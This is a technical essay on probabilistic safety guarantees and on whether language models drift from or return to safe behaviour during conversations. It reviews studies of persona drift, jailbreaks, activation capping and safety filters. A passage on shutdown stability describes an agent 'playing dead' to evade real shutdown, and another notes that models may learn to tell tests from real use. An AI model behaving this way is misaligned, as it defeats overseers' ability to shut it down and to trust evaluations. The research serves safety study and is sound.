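Multiplying chances requires a figure for the risk at each step, which is often unavailable. A certificate can avoid the need for one. In a worst-case proof, a Lyapunov function has to fall at every step outside the target. With random disturbances, it is enough that the function doesn't rise on average. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a *supermartingale*. If a supermartingale W is never negative and starts at W₀, then

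chance that W ever reaches λ ≤ W₀/λ.

This is Ville's inequality. To prove it, we freeze W when it first reaches λ. The frozen quantity can't rise on average either, so its average at any later step K is at most W₀. If q is the chance that W has reached λ by step K, the frozen quantity is at least λ with probability q and at least zero otherwise, so its average is at least qλ. Therefore q is at most W₀/λ. This bound does not depend on K, so it covers all future time. For example, a gambler who starts with £10, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding £100.

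The inequality can enlarge the recovery region in the worked example, where next x = 0.9x + 0.004x³ + w and S runs from −2 to 2. With w limited to 0.1 in size, the worst-case analysis excluded a start at x = 4.5. Suppose that w is random, still never exceeds 0.1 in size, and averages zero whatever happened before. Between 2 and 4.75, the correction is always at least 0.0463. Let W = e^(θx), with θ > 0. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, shows that the disturbance multiplies the average of W by at most e^(0.005θ²) per step. The correction multiplies it by at most e^(−0.0463θ). These two bounds cancel at θ = 9.26, so W is a supermartingale while x stays in this band.

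The chance that x climbs from 4.5 to 4.75 before it returns to S is therefore at most e^(−9.26 × 0.25), or about 9.9 percent. The state could also still be in the band after 200 steps, but only if the disturbances add up to at least 6.76. By the same lemma, the chance of that is about one in 90,000. Together, these bounds give a probabilistic basin guarantee with R from −4.5 to 4.5, T = 200 and δ = 0.1. Once the state is back in S, it stays there because S is robustly forward-invariant at this disturbance limit.

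Knowing more about the disturbances gives a better bound. If every value of w between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely, the two effects balance at θ of about 37.6, and the chance of reaching 4.75 first is at most about 0.008 percent. But the argument fails if the disturbances don't average zero, as with the constant outward push that ruled out 4.5 in the worst case.

### Why a horizon has to be named

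Engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, or bell curve, which puts no limit on the size of a push. From any state in S, the next push then has at least some fixed chance p > 0 of carrying the system out. The chance of staying in S for K steps is therefore at most (1 − p)^K, which shrinks to zero as K grows.

The state in the worked example is also certain to escape for good if the system runs forever, because at every step there is some chance of a push that takes x far past 5. There the rule drives x outward, and the cubic term grows so quickly that later noise may never bring it back.

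*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) states as a general rule that a system with unbounded disturbances will leave any bounded set with probability 1 over an infinite horizon. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) calls this probability "trivially 1" and computes safety over a finite horizon instead.

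*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example where even an ideal controller fails quickly. The safe set runs from −1 to 1. At each step the controller can aim the next state at any number, but normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 is then added. Aiming at 0 is the best choice, and the state still lands outside the safe set more than 30 percent of the time. The chance of staying in it for ten steps is about 2 percent.

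Certain escape may still be a very long way off. Take the worked example again, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, so that about a third of the pushes exceed the old limit. Let W = e^(7x²), which is 1 at x = 0 and about 1.4 trillion at the edge of S. While x is in S, the average of W can rise, but by at most about 0.2 per step. The freezing argument still works if we allow for that rise, and it gives

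chance of leaving S within K steps ≤ (1 + 0.2K) / 1.4 trillion.

The bound is about one in 7 million over a million steps and about one in 7,000 over a billion. After roughly 7 trillion steps, it exceeds 1 and is uninformative. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles to 0.2, the same calculation with a flatter W gives a bound that is useless after about 5,500 steps. A guarantee of this kind therefore needs a stated horizon and a reliable estimate of the noise, and a modest error in the noise estimate can matter more than a large change in the horizon.

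Ville's inequality can be very loose because it uses only averages. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames replace it with Freedman's inequality, which also uses the variance of each step and a limit on how far the safety margin can fall below its expected value in one step. In one of their comparisons, the margin never exceeds 10, the run lasts 100 steps, and no step falls more than 1 below expectation. Suppose the margin starts at 5 and doesn't fall on average. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of failure at 50 percent. Freedman's bounds it at 0.3 percent if each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, but at 88 percent if the standard deviation is 1. Neither bound is always better, so an analyst can use whichever is smaller.

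### When permanent safety is possible

A hard limit on the disturbances makes permanent safety possible, but only under a strict condition, which Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) identify in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). They assume that the dynamics are known and continuous, and that the safe set is closed and bounded. The disturbances are independent draws from one unknown distribution over a known, closed and bounded range, and every part of that range has some chance of occurring.

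The central lemma is that if the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from at least one starting state, then the safe set contains a smaller set that the system leaves with probability zero. This is surprising at first, because a chance of perhaps 1 percent from one state implies certainty from another.

1. Let V(x) be the chance of staying safe forever from x. V has a largest value m somewhere in the safe set, and m is positive by assumption.
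2. V(x) is the average of V over the possible next states, with unsafe states counted as zero.
3. At a state where V equals m, that average is m. No next state can exceed m, so almost every next state must also have the value m.
4. A system that starts where V equals m therefore stays among such states with probability 1. They are all safe, so m must be 1.

Wu and colleagues then strengthen "with probability 1" to "under every allowed disturbance". If some allowed disturbance could take a state out of the smaller set, then by continuity all disturbances close enough to it would do the same. Together, these disturbances have a positive chance of occurring, which contradicts the lemma. So either the safe set contains a robustly forward-invariant set, or the chance of permanent safety is zero from every starting state.

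In the worked example, a small change in the limit on w separates the two cases. If w is random and can take any value up to 0.19 in size, the interval from about −2.6 to 2.6 is robustly invariant, so a state that starts there never leaves. A limit of 0.2 exceeds the correcting force everywhere, so the state will eventually leave any interval we choose. Leaving could take a very long time, because it requires a long run of outward pushes near the limit, so the two systems might look identical over a short horizon.

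The theorem also suggests a method. Wu and colleagues first compute a robustly invariant set, which requires only the dynamics and the range of the disturbances. They then use sampled disturbances to build a function h that should grow by at least a fixed factor at each step until the system reaches this set. Because h has an upper limit outside the set, this growth can last at most some number of steps K. If each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − p, the system reaches the set safely within K steps with probability at least (1 − p)^K. Once there, it stays in the set under any disturbance in the given range, so the same lower bound on the probability of staying safe holds for all time.

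In their first example, the safe set is a disc and the largest robustly invariant set covers 10 percent of it. A method that requires h to grow under every possible disturbance can't certify anything outside that 10 percent. With p = 0.03, the sampled version certified about 87 percent of the disc, at various probabilities. From one starting point, the system needs at most two risky steps, so it stays safe forever with probability at least 0.97², or 94 percent. An earlier method of theirs assumes a 3 percent risk at every step, so its bound for the same point is close to zero after 100 steps. The new bound is higher because the system returns to a region where disturbances can no longer make it unsafe.

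The 99.9 percent confidence in all these results describes the sampling procedure, not the system's behaviour. If many analysts each drew fresh samples and ran the procedure, at most about one in a thousand would obtain a false certificate. Raising confidence takes fewer additional samples than raising reliability, because the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p but only with the logarithm of the inverse of the allowed rate of false certificates.

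Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, combine the two probabilities instead. Their simulated car has to keep its lane on a road with unknown friction. The controller maintains and updates a belief about the friction, and averages the chance of staying safe over both this belief and the random disturbances. The average stays above a chosen level at every step, for a horizon of fixed length. A single number is convenient for a controller that has to act immediately, but a figure of 99 percent doesn't show whether the remaining doubt comes from the disturbances or from the unknown friction. The figure is also too high if the initial belief underestimates the chance of ice.

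### Learning the dynamics without leaving the region

Wu and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known. If the dynamics are unknown, the controller has to learn them by trying actions, some of which may push the system out of its recovery region. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) gave an early method for learning the region while keeping the system inside it.

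The guarantee depends on three assumptions. Nearby states and actions must lead to nearby results, because otherwise the learner couldn't use one experiment to predict the next. The learner must have a statistical model whose error bars contain the true dynamics everywhere, at every stage of learning, with probability at least 1 − δ. It must also start with a controller that already works in some small region.

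The method takes the pessimistic end of each error bar and finds the largest region in which a Lyapunov function decreases. From the experiments inside that region that would keep the system there even under the pessimistic prediction, it picks the one with the most uncertain outcome. The measurement narrows the error bars, so the certified region can grow. If exploration reaches the edge, the last verified controller takes over. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified region lies inside the true recovery region, and no experiment drives the system out.

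This probability measures only confidence in the error bars, because the system has no random disturbances. If the error bars are right, the learner can run any number of experiments without leaving the region. The risk therefore does not build up with each experiment, unlike the 1 percent per shock above.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor had to balance upright. The learner's initial model underestimated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell. However, the test did not use the full guarantee. The theoretical error bars were so wide that learning would have been slow, so the researchers fixed them at two standard deviations. This gives high confidence at each state separately, which is weaker than high confidence at all states at once.

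### When safe experiments reveal too little

The pendulum can repeat its experiments because it can still recover after each one. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) asks what happens if gathering information uses up the safety margin.

The main example is a device that may be healthy or worn. In each round, the controller chooses a command u, from 0 up to some maximum, and earns a reward of u. If the device is worn, the command also uses up a limited thermal margin in proportion to u², while a healthy device loses no margin. A noisy sensor gives a reading that depends on the wear multiplied by u, so small commands reveal very little about the wear. The controller has to be safe in either case because the device's condition is unknown.

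Saligrama uses *commitment* to mean the first action that would leave a worn device with no safe way to continue. Evidence that the device is healthy has to arrive before that action, because the reading from the action itself comes too late to justify taking it. Until then, the sum of the squared commands can't exceed what a worn device could bear. The total evidence is proportional to that sum, so it is also limited, and waiting longer or splitting the commands into smaller ones doesn't raise the limit.

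Suppose the maximum command, the thermal margin, the wear and the sensor noise are all 1, and the device runs for 1,000 rounds. A controller that knew the device was healthy would earn 1,000, while one that always stayed within the worn device's limit would earn at most about 32. If the allowed chance of a violation is one in a million, committing reliably requires evidence of about 14, measured as the average logarithm of the odds between the two explanations. At most 0.5 is available, and a longer run would raise the requirement without providing more evidence. Saligrama's bound implies that even if the device is healthy, any safe controller fails to commit at least 30 percent of the time and loses an average of about 290 or more of the possible reward.

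Long-run results are better if safe experiments are informative, repeatable and end in a state from which the controller can continue. In a braking example, full braking is both the safest action and the one that reveals the most about the system. The total loss from not knowing the system then grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round tends to zero. Returning to a safe state therefore also helps the controller learn, because it can then run the next experiment.

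### When the environment changes slightly

Certificates and confidence levels refer to the system that the analyst modelled or sampled, but a deployed agent may face a slightly different one. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether good behaviour survives such a change. They focus on agents that don't resist shutdown, reasoning that a power-seeking agent would almost always avoid it. The target set consists of shutdown states, which the agent can't leave.

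They model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions, the chance of each next state and the rewards. Suppose that in the original environment, every strategy within ε of the best possible reward reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. They prove that there is then a threshold d, between 0 and 1, for how much the environment can change. If a new environment differs from the original by less than d and its shutdown states are isolated, every strategy within ε/2 of the best possible reward reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average.

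The theorem treats two states as close if the same action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close. The isolation condition requires every non-shutdown state in the new environment to be more than √d away from every shutdown state. If d is 0.0001, for example, that distance must be more than 0.01.

A counterexample shows why the condition is needed. Gunter and colleagues add a state that closely resembles shutdown. An agent in this state receives almost no reward and almost always stays there, but one action gives it a tiny chance per step of returning to normal operation. They then redirect every route to shutdown into this state. By their measure, this change to the environment can be as small as we like, yet the agent never reaches real shutdown. They call this "playing dead", after similar behaviour seen in digital organisms.

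A test could easily miss it. If the chance of leaving is one in a thousand per step, an agent that always takes this action stays for 1,000 steps on average. An observer who watches for 100 steps has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it leave. In the worked example's terms, the agent appears to have returned to S but is still outside.

A second theorem covers agents whose strategy is fixed, such as a language model with fixed weights. Here a state includes the model's embedding of its input, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. Gunter and colleagues prove that a small enough change to the environment can't cause a sudden drop in the probability of eventual shutdown, and they bound how fast that probability can fall. With one shutdown state, the bound is r(1 + r) per unit of change, where r = 1/(1 − λ) and λ is close to 1 if the agent tends to shut down slowly.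 The bound is 110 for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99, so an agent that is slow to shut down may be much more sensitive to small changes.

For language models, the bound is probably too weak to use as it stands. The measure of change multiplies any shift in the embeddings by the number of states, which is enormous for text, so a slight rewording can count as a large change. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be impractically small. Their definition of safety is also narrow, because an agent can resist shutdown for a while, do damage and still count as safe if it shuts down later. Any agent would count as safe if it had a tiny chance of shutting down added to every step.

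They also expect the problem to get harder as models improve. A more capable model can better distinguish a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two will be further apart, and a guarantee that covers only small differences may no longer extend from tests to real use. Developers can at least measure that distance directly.

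## Do language models drift back to safe behaviour during a conversation?

While a model answers users, its weights normally stay fixed, so its state is the conversation so far. Each turn only adds text, so this state can't return to an earlier value, but the behaviour it produces can. The safe set S therefore consists of all conversations, of any length, from which the model would still act acceptably.

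### Divergence that levels off

Many researchers expect small errors to compound as a conversation gets longer. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a finite level. At each turn they give the same history to a test model and to a reference model, GPT-4.1, and compare the probabilities that the two assign to possible next words. Their measure D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the probabilities are identical, and it grows as the test model favours words that the reference model treats as unlikely. They describe its movement with a recurrence:

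D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t).

Here g is the divergence's systematic tendency to rise or fall from its current level, η is noise no larger than ε, and δ is the effect of a corrective message such as a reminder of the goal. If g is negative whenever D is high, it acts as a restoring force, like the correction in the worked example. The equilibrium D* is the level at which the average change is zero.

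In their first experiment, Dongre and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2 7B on an eight-turn writing task. Each model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. Each later turn brought a stronger request that conflicted with these rules, such as a request for a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote. In some runs, reminders at turns 3 and 6 restated the rules. Divergence rose and fell from turn to turn but did not grow steadily.

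The second experiment uses τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with a shop or an airline. The test model plays the customer, who has a goal and some constraints, such as taking no flight before 11 a.m. The test model gets reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7. Another model, OpenAI's o1, scores each customer message from 1 to 5 for how well it fits the goal and the character.

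| Model playing the customer | Divergence without reminders | Divergence with reminders | Change | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | −7.5% | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | −6.5% | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | −11.8% | 2.69 → 3.42 |

These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so they may understate its effect on later turns. Dongre and colleagues report a second set of divergences, all between 0.2 and 0.6, with reductions of 16 to 42 percent. The two sets are hard to reconcile, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both show a reduction.

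### What noise alone would produce

Reminders come from outside, so their success doesn't show that a model returns without help. For that claim, Dongre and colleagues rely on a regression. They fit a straight line to the change in divergence as a function of its present level:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + noise.

They interpret a negative slope b as a restoring force and −a/b as the equilibrium. All six of their fits have a negative slope.

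However, a process with no restoring force can produce the same result. Suppose each turn's divergence is an independent random draw with mean m and variance σ². The change from one turn to the next is the new deviation from m minus the old one. Its covariance with the old deviation is −σ², so regressing the change on the old divergence gives a slope of −1. The variance of the change is 2σ², and the regression line accounts for σ² of it, so R² (the share of variance explained) is 0.5. The estimated equilibrium is m. Similarly, the roll after a six is usually lower, even though dice rolls are independent.

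| Series | Slope b | R² | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise (theory) | −1 | 0.5 | the mean |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.957 | 0.494 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with reminders | −1.250 | 0.626 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.049 | 0.494 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with reminders | −1.007 | 0.278 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.432 | 0.723 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reminders | −2.444 | 0.538 | 17.6 |

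Two of the three fits without reminders almost exactly match the slope of −1 expected from independent noise. The others are further away, but each fit probably uses only seven data points. The rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report are all multiples of 1/28, up to rounding, as they would be for seven pairs of values, and an eight-turn run contains seven changes. With seven points, the standard error of the slope is roughly 0.4, so five of the six slopes are within about one standard error of −1.

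A short series can also give a negative slope when nothing is correcting it. A random walk, which adds an independent push at every step, usually does so over eight turns. Every value after the highest is lower and every value after the lowest is higher, so the series seems to turn back towards its average. A negative slope therefore can't rule out the accumulating drift that carried x out of S in the worked example without correction.

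With a slope of −1, the recurrence reduces to D(t+1) = a + noise, so the current divergence has no effect on the next. This could be called a perfect restoring force because it removes every deviation in a single turn, but these are only deviations from whatever level the conversation has reached. If a user had moved a model to a harmful level and the model stayed there, the regression would give the same slope.

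Reminders also don't lower every estimated equilibrium, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift. The estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rises from 14.8 to 15.7. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the estimate is 17.6, but the fitted slope of −2.444 means that each deviation from that level changes sign and becomes 44 percent larger at the next turn, so the series could not settle there. This is more likely to be a poor fit than a real instability, because there are so few points.

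The theory has an error too. Dongre and colleagues give the bound

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. They say that reminders lower the equilibrium when δ̄ exceeds ε. But the last term is then negative, while the first shrinks towards zero, so the bound eventually requires a distance to be less than zero. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, for example, it approaches −2.

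A steady downward push creates a new equilibrium for D, and the mistake is to treat the push as bringing D closer to the old one. If the restoring force is linear and the push is constant, the new equilibrium is D* − δ̄/(1 − λ), and D ends up within ε/(1 − λ) of it. The corrected result supports the claim that reminders can lower divergence, provided a restoring force exists.

### Pushing a conversation and then letting go

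Researchers can distinguish a restoring force from noise by deliberately disturbing a conversation. They copy the conversation, apply a known disturbance to one copy, and compare the two copies over the turns after the disturbance ends. If the gap between them closes, the model has returned. Noise affects both copies and averages out over many pairs. This test is easier to run on language models than on cars or climates, because researchers can copy the entire context exactly and run it as often as needed.

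Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, ran a test of this type on factual questions. A simulated user insists on one wrong answer with growing force over several turns, then withdraws the pressure. The wrong-answer gap is the probability the model gives that answer afterwards minus the probability it gives without any pressure. Shnaidman tested seven open-weight models on two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions, giving 14 pairs of model and question set. A pair counted as restored only if the wrong-answer gap, accuracy and three other averages were all close to their values without pressure.

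| What follows the pressure | Pressured history | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | kept | 2 |
| User retracts the claim | kept | 2 |
| A system message warns about the pressure | kept | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | kept | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the history | replaced | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the factual task replaces the history | replaced | 12 |
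| Researcher deletes the pressured turns | removed | 14 |

Most models moved part of the way back after a request to ignore the pressure, but by very different amounts. On the harder question set, Mistral 7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9 percent without pressure, 92 percent under pressure and 75 percent after the request. For Qwen2.5 7B on a set about common misconceptions, the figures were 10, 93 and 11 percent. Qwen ended much further from its starting point on the harder set, at 34 percent after the request compared with 8 percent without pressure. The size of the basin, if there is one, depends on the subject as well as the model.

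Several controls suggest that the user's advocacy caused the gap. Long neutral conversations left no gap. Histories that merely contained the wrong answer left average gaps of 5 to 17 percentage points, compared with 30 when a user had argued for it. However, the history also contains the model's own replies under pressure, so part of the effect may come from the model staying consistent with them.

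For the five most affected pairs, Shnaidman also removed the pressure one stage at a time. The average gap was 46 points with the full history, 41 without the strongest message, 28 without the two strongest stages, and zero only after all the pressured turns were gone. Deleting those turns restores the behaviour by replacing the state from outside, rather than through the system's own dynamics.

A strong enough correction can also work without deleting the pressured history. When Shnaidman kept that history but added trusted evidence, average accuracy rose from 37 to 93 percent. The evidence came from the answer key, so this is an upper limit on what a real system could achieve by looking things up. Shnaidman also measured the answer straight after each repair, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining error would fade over further ordinary turns. An incorrect multiple-choice answer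 is also only a rough proxy for unsafe behaviour.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) use copies to study real conversations instead of staged ones. They collected 57 long sessions in which people worked with AI agents, mostly on software. At various points they copy the session, ask the copy a question such as which programming language it likes best, and then discard the copy, leaving the original session unaffected. For comparison, they ask the same question after meaningless text of the same length. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it keeps to the usual style of an AI assistant, which tends to disclaim personal preferences.

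The shift in style was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards, so it did not grow as the conversation got longer. It also persisted through compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary to save space. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03 points. Shnaidman's summaries usually restored behaviour, but Shnaidman designed them to leave out the user's advocacy, whereas ordinary compaction is meant to preserve the work.

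One short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI without preferences and showed it the desired format brought nearly every model back to the usual style. A similar exchange that didn't mention the assistant's character restored compliance with output formats equally well, so the recovery may come from any fresh instruction rather than from a pull towards the assistant's character.

The size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. Judge models from five families disagreed even about its average direction, although they agreed on which models drifted more than others. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. These results concern the stability of a style and provide little evidence about S, since naming a favourite programming language doesn't make an agent dangerous.

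### An axis for the assistant's character

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looks for drift in a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, but the models can play many other characters. The researchers studied the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

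The researchers asked each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. A judge model removed answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a point in activation space for each role. They found a point for the model's default assistant in the same way. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the default assistant.

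The axis is close to the direction along which the roles differ most. In all three models, consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards lie near the other. Pushing activations away from the assistant's end made the models invent human biographies more readily. Pushing them towards it made the models give fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training.

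Lu and colleagues tested how the position changes during a conversation by having other AI models play users for up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of topic. Coding conversations stayed near the assistant's end throughout, and writing conversations mostly did. Conversations that resembled therapy or explored the nature of AI moved far from it. The lowest positions followed messages in which the simulated users asked the model to reflect on itself, demanded accounts of its experience, disclosed distress or requested a particular literary voice.

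The content of the latest user message predicted the model's position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous turn (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If so, a push has little lasting effect, and whether the model returns depends on what the user writes next.

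The regression alone can't settle this, because messages within one conversation resemble each other. A user who has described distress for ten turns will probably do so again in the eleventh, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones. Separating the effect of the latest message from that of the history would again require a perturbation, in which two copies of the model with different histories receive the same next message.

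One of their examples comes close. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and its position fell far from the assistant's end. In the following turns, questions about the character's background lowered the position, and requests for ordinary explanations raised it. After enough explanations, the position returned to the normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request, for help with a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered such requests before.

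Lu and colleagues take this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". It is the best example of a return in their study, but it is a single conversation, and the user's ordinary questions helped cause the return. The return was also incomplete, because Qwen still gave harmful help half the time when its position was back in the normal range. Since the return took several explanations, the push must have had some lasting effect, so the latest message alone did not set the model's position.

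### Holding the model in place

The researchers also tried to prevent drift directly. Their method, *activation capping*, sets a minimum for the position along the axis and corrects any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the axis as a vector of length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis and τ is the minimum position. If the position is 3 and τ is 5, the bracket is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the position becomes 5. If the position is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change.

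They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data, which is about the default assistant's average position. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts by nearly 60 percent, while scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, a shorter account of the same work, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeed 65 to 89 percent of the time, so even a 60 percent reduction leaves more than a quarter of them working. The researchers also chose the settings using these same tests, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse.

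They then replayed several troubling conversations with the same user messages. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening its consciousness, even as the user mentioned worried relatives. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

Capping keeps the position at the chosen layers from falling below τ, whatever the user writes. In control terms, it makes a region of activations invariant. However, this guarantee covers only position on the axis, which is a proxy for safe behaviour. Position after one turn had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the next, so it accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. For example, the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but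 the demon gives more harmful answers. Capping is also an added controller, like a learned safety filter, so its success doesn't show that the model would return to the region unaided.

Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers models towards the assistant's region but "only loosely tethers them to it". They give good evidence that the tether is loose. A single role instruction can move a model out of the region, and so can an ordinary conversation about grief in which the user isn't trying to cause trouble. But "tether" also suggests that something pulls the model back once the user stops pushing, and in most of these conversations the user never stopped. The results therefore mainly show how easily models leave the region.

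This distinction affects what a developer should do. If a model returns after a few neutral turns, a short change of subject might be enough to bring it back. If the latest message largely determines its position, a user who keeps describing their distress will keep the model away from the assistant's region, however long the conversation lasts. The three models are well behind the current frontier, and none of them used step-by-step reasoning in these tests. Newer models may stay in that region more reliably, but outside researchers can't check this on closed models because the method requires access to activations.

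### A stable place need not be a safe one

A strong pull is useful only if it leads to S. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, and subtracted the average for its topic. Debates between copies started close together and ended in a different region for each model. These regions reappeared when the researchers repeated runs with new random seeds or removed the instructions to take sides.

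When two different models debated, their replies moved towards each other's regions. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted its partners' replies strongly while its own moved little, and GPT-4.1 nano was easy to move. Where a model's replies settle therefore depends on its partner. The regions are "attractor-like" in that runs repeatedly end there. But every debate on a topic began with the same statement, and the researchers did not perturb a settled conversation to see whether it returned, so the width of any basin is unknown.

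The regions where conversations settle are not necessarily desirable. Ko and Geiping cite an earlier Anthropic report on conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. At least 90 percent of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, a state that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". This state was very stable but useless for completing a task. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) makes the same point about models that simulate people in long studies. Regularly restating a character's full description reduced drift, but this preserves an inaccurate or stereotyped character just as well as an accurate one.

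### Recovery after a harmful reply

*Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study, avoids this problem by assessing safety directly. In a two-hour challenge, 48 master's students tried to make Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, produce harmful content. The researchers kept 597 of the conversations and used a moderation model, Llama Guard, to label every reply as safe or unsafe.

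They count a *recovery* when a safe reply follows an unsafe one. The recovery is absolute if the model stays safe until the end of the conversation, and temporary if another unsafe reply comes later. They also measure how many turns the model remains unsafe before it recovers and how long it then stays safe. The first measure roughly corresponds to the return time of a basin guarantee, and the second to the durability that some control engineers score alongside it.

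The researchers ran the analysis with two versions of Llama Guard, which have 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | 1B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 77% | 70% |
| Conversations with an unsafe reply | 202 | 193 |
| Of these, conversations with a recovery | 87 (43%) | 66 (34%) |
| Conversations with several recoveries | 19 | 5 |
| Average turns unsafe before a recovery | 1.6 | 2.1 |
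| Average turns safe after a recovery | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Under either judge's ratings, most conversations that became unsafe never recovered. The ratings differ considerably on how quickly the model recovers and how long it then stays safe, even though both judges rated the same conversations. For hateful content, the smaller judge's ratings show the model recovering after 1.3 turns on average and then staying safe for 5.8 turns, compared with 2.6 and 2.3 turns under the larger judge's ratings.

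A judge's errors can also put false recoveries in the record. If a model gives ten safe replies in a row and the judge has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one, there is a 37 percent chance that the record contains an unsafe reply followed by a safe one. If the model instead gives ten harmful replies and the judge has a 20 percent chance of missing each one, the chance of a false recovery is 86 percent. Longer conversations provide more opportunities for such errors, and conversations with a recovery lasted 8 to 10 turns on average, compared with about 4 for the whole set.

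The average time to recovery is probably too low as well, because it leaves out conversations in which the language model never recovered, as may have happened with the median return times in the climate model. The students also tended to stop once an attack had worked, so many conversations ended before the language model had much chance to recover.

The study also can't show why a model recovered. In the study's example, the model gives four unsafe replies and then a safe one, after the student has stopped attacking. The safe reply could be a return to safe behaviour or just a harmless answer to a harmless question. A researcher could test this by making the same harmful request in a copy of the conversation after the apparent recovery and in a fresh conversation, then comparing how often the model complies.

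## Can an added controller steer an AI agent away from failure?

Language models don't reliably return to safe behaviour by themselves, so researchers have tried adding a controller that corrects them. A simple example is activation capping, which reacts to the model's current position along a single direction. More complex controllers estimate where an agent is heading and intervene before it gets there.

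Engineers call such a controller a *safety filter*. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, build one for language-model agents from three parts. A monitor scores each action the agent proposes. A fallback policy supplies a safer action. A switching rule executes the agent's action if its score is positive and the fallback's action otherwise. The filter doesn't alter the agent, so the same filter can protect several models.

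Most existing guardrails for language models consist only of a monitor, and the system refuses to act when the monitor flags something. That works for a request for bomb-making instructions, because a refusal does no harm. But if an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to act will not prevent a crash.

### From present distance to avoidable failure

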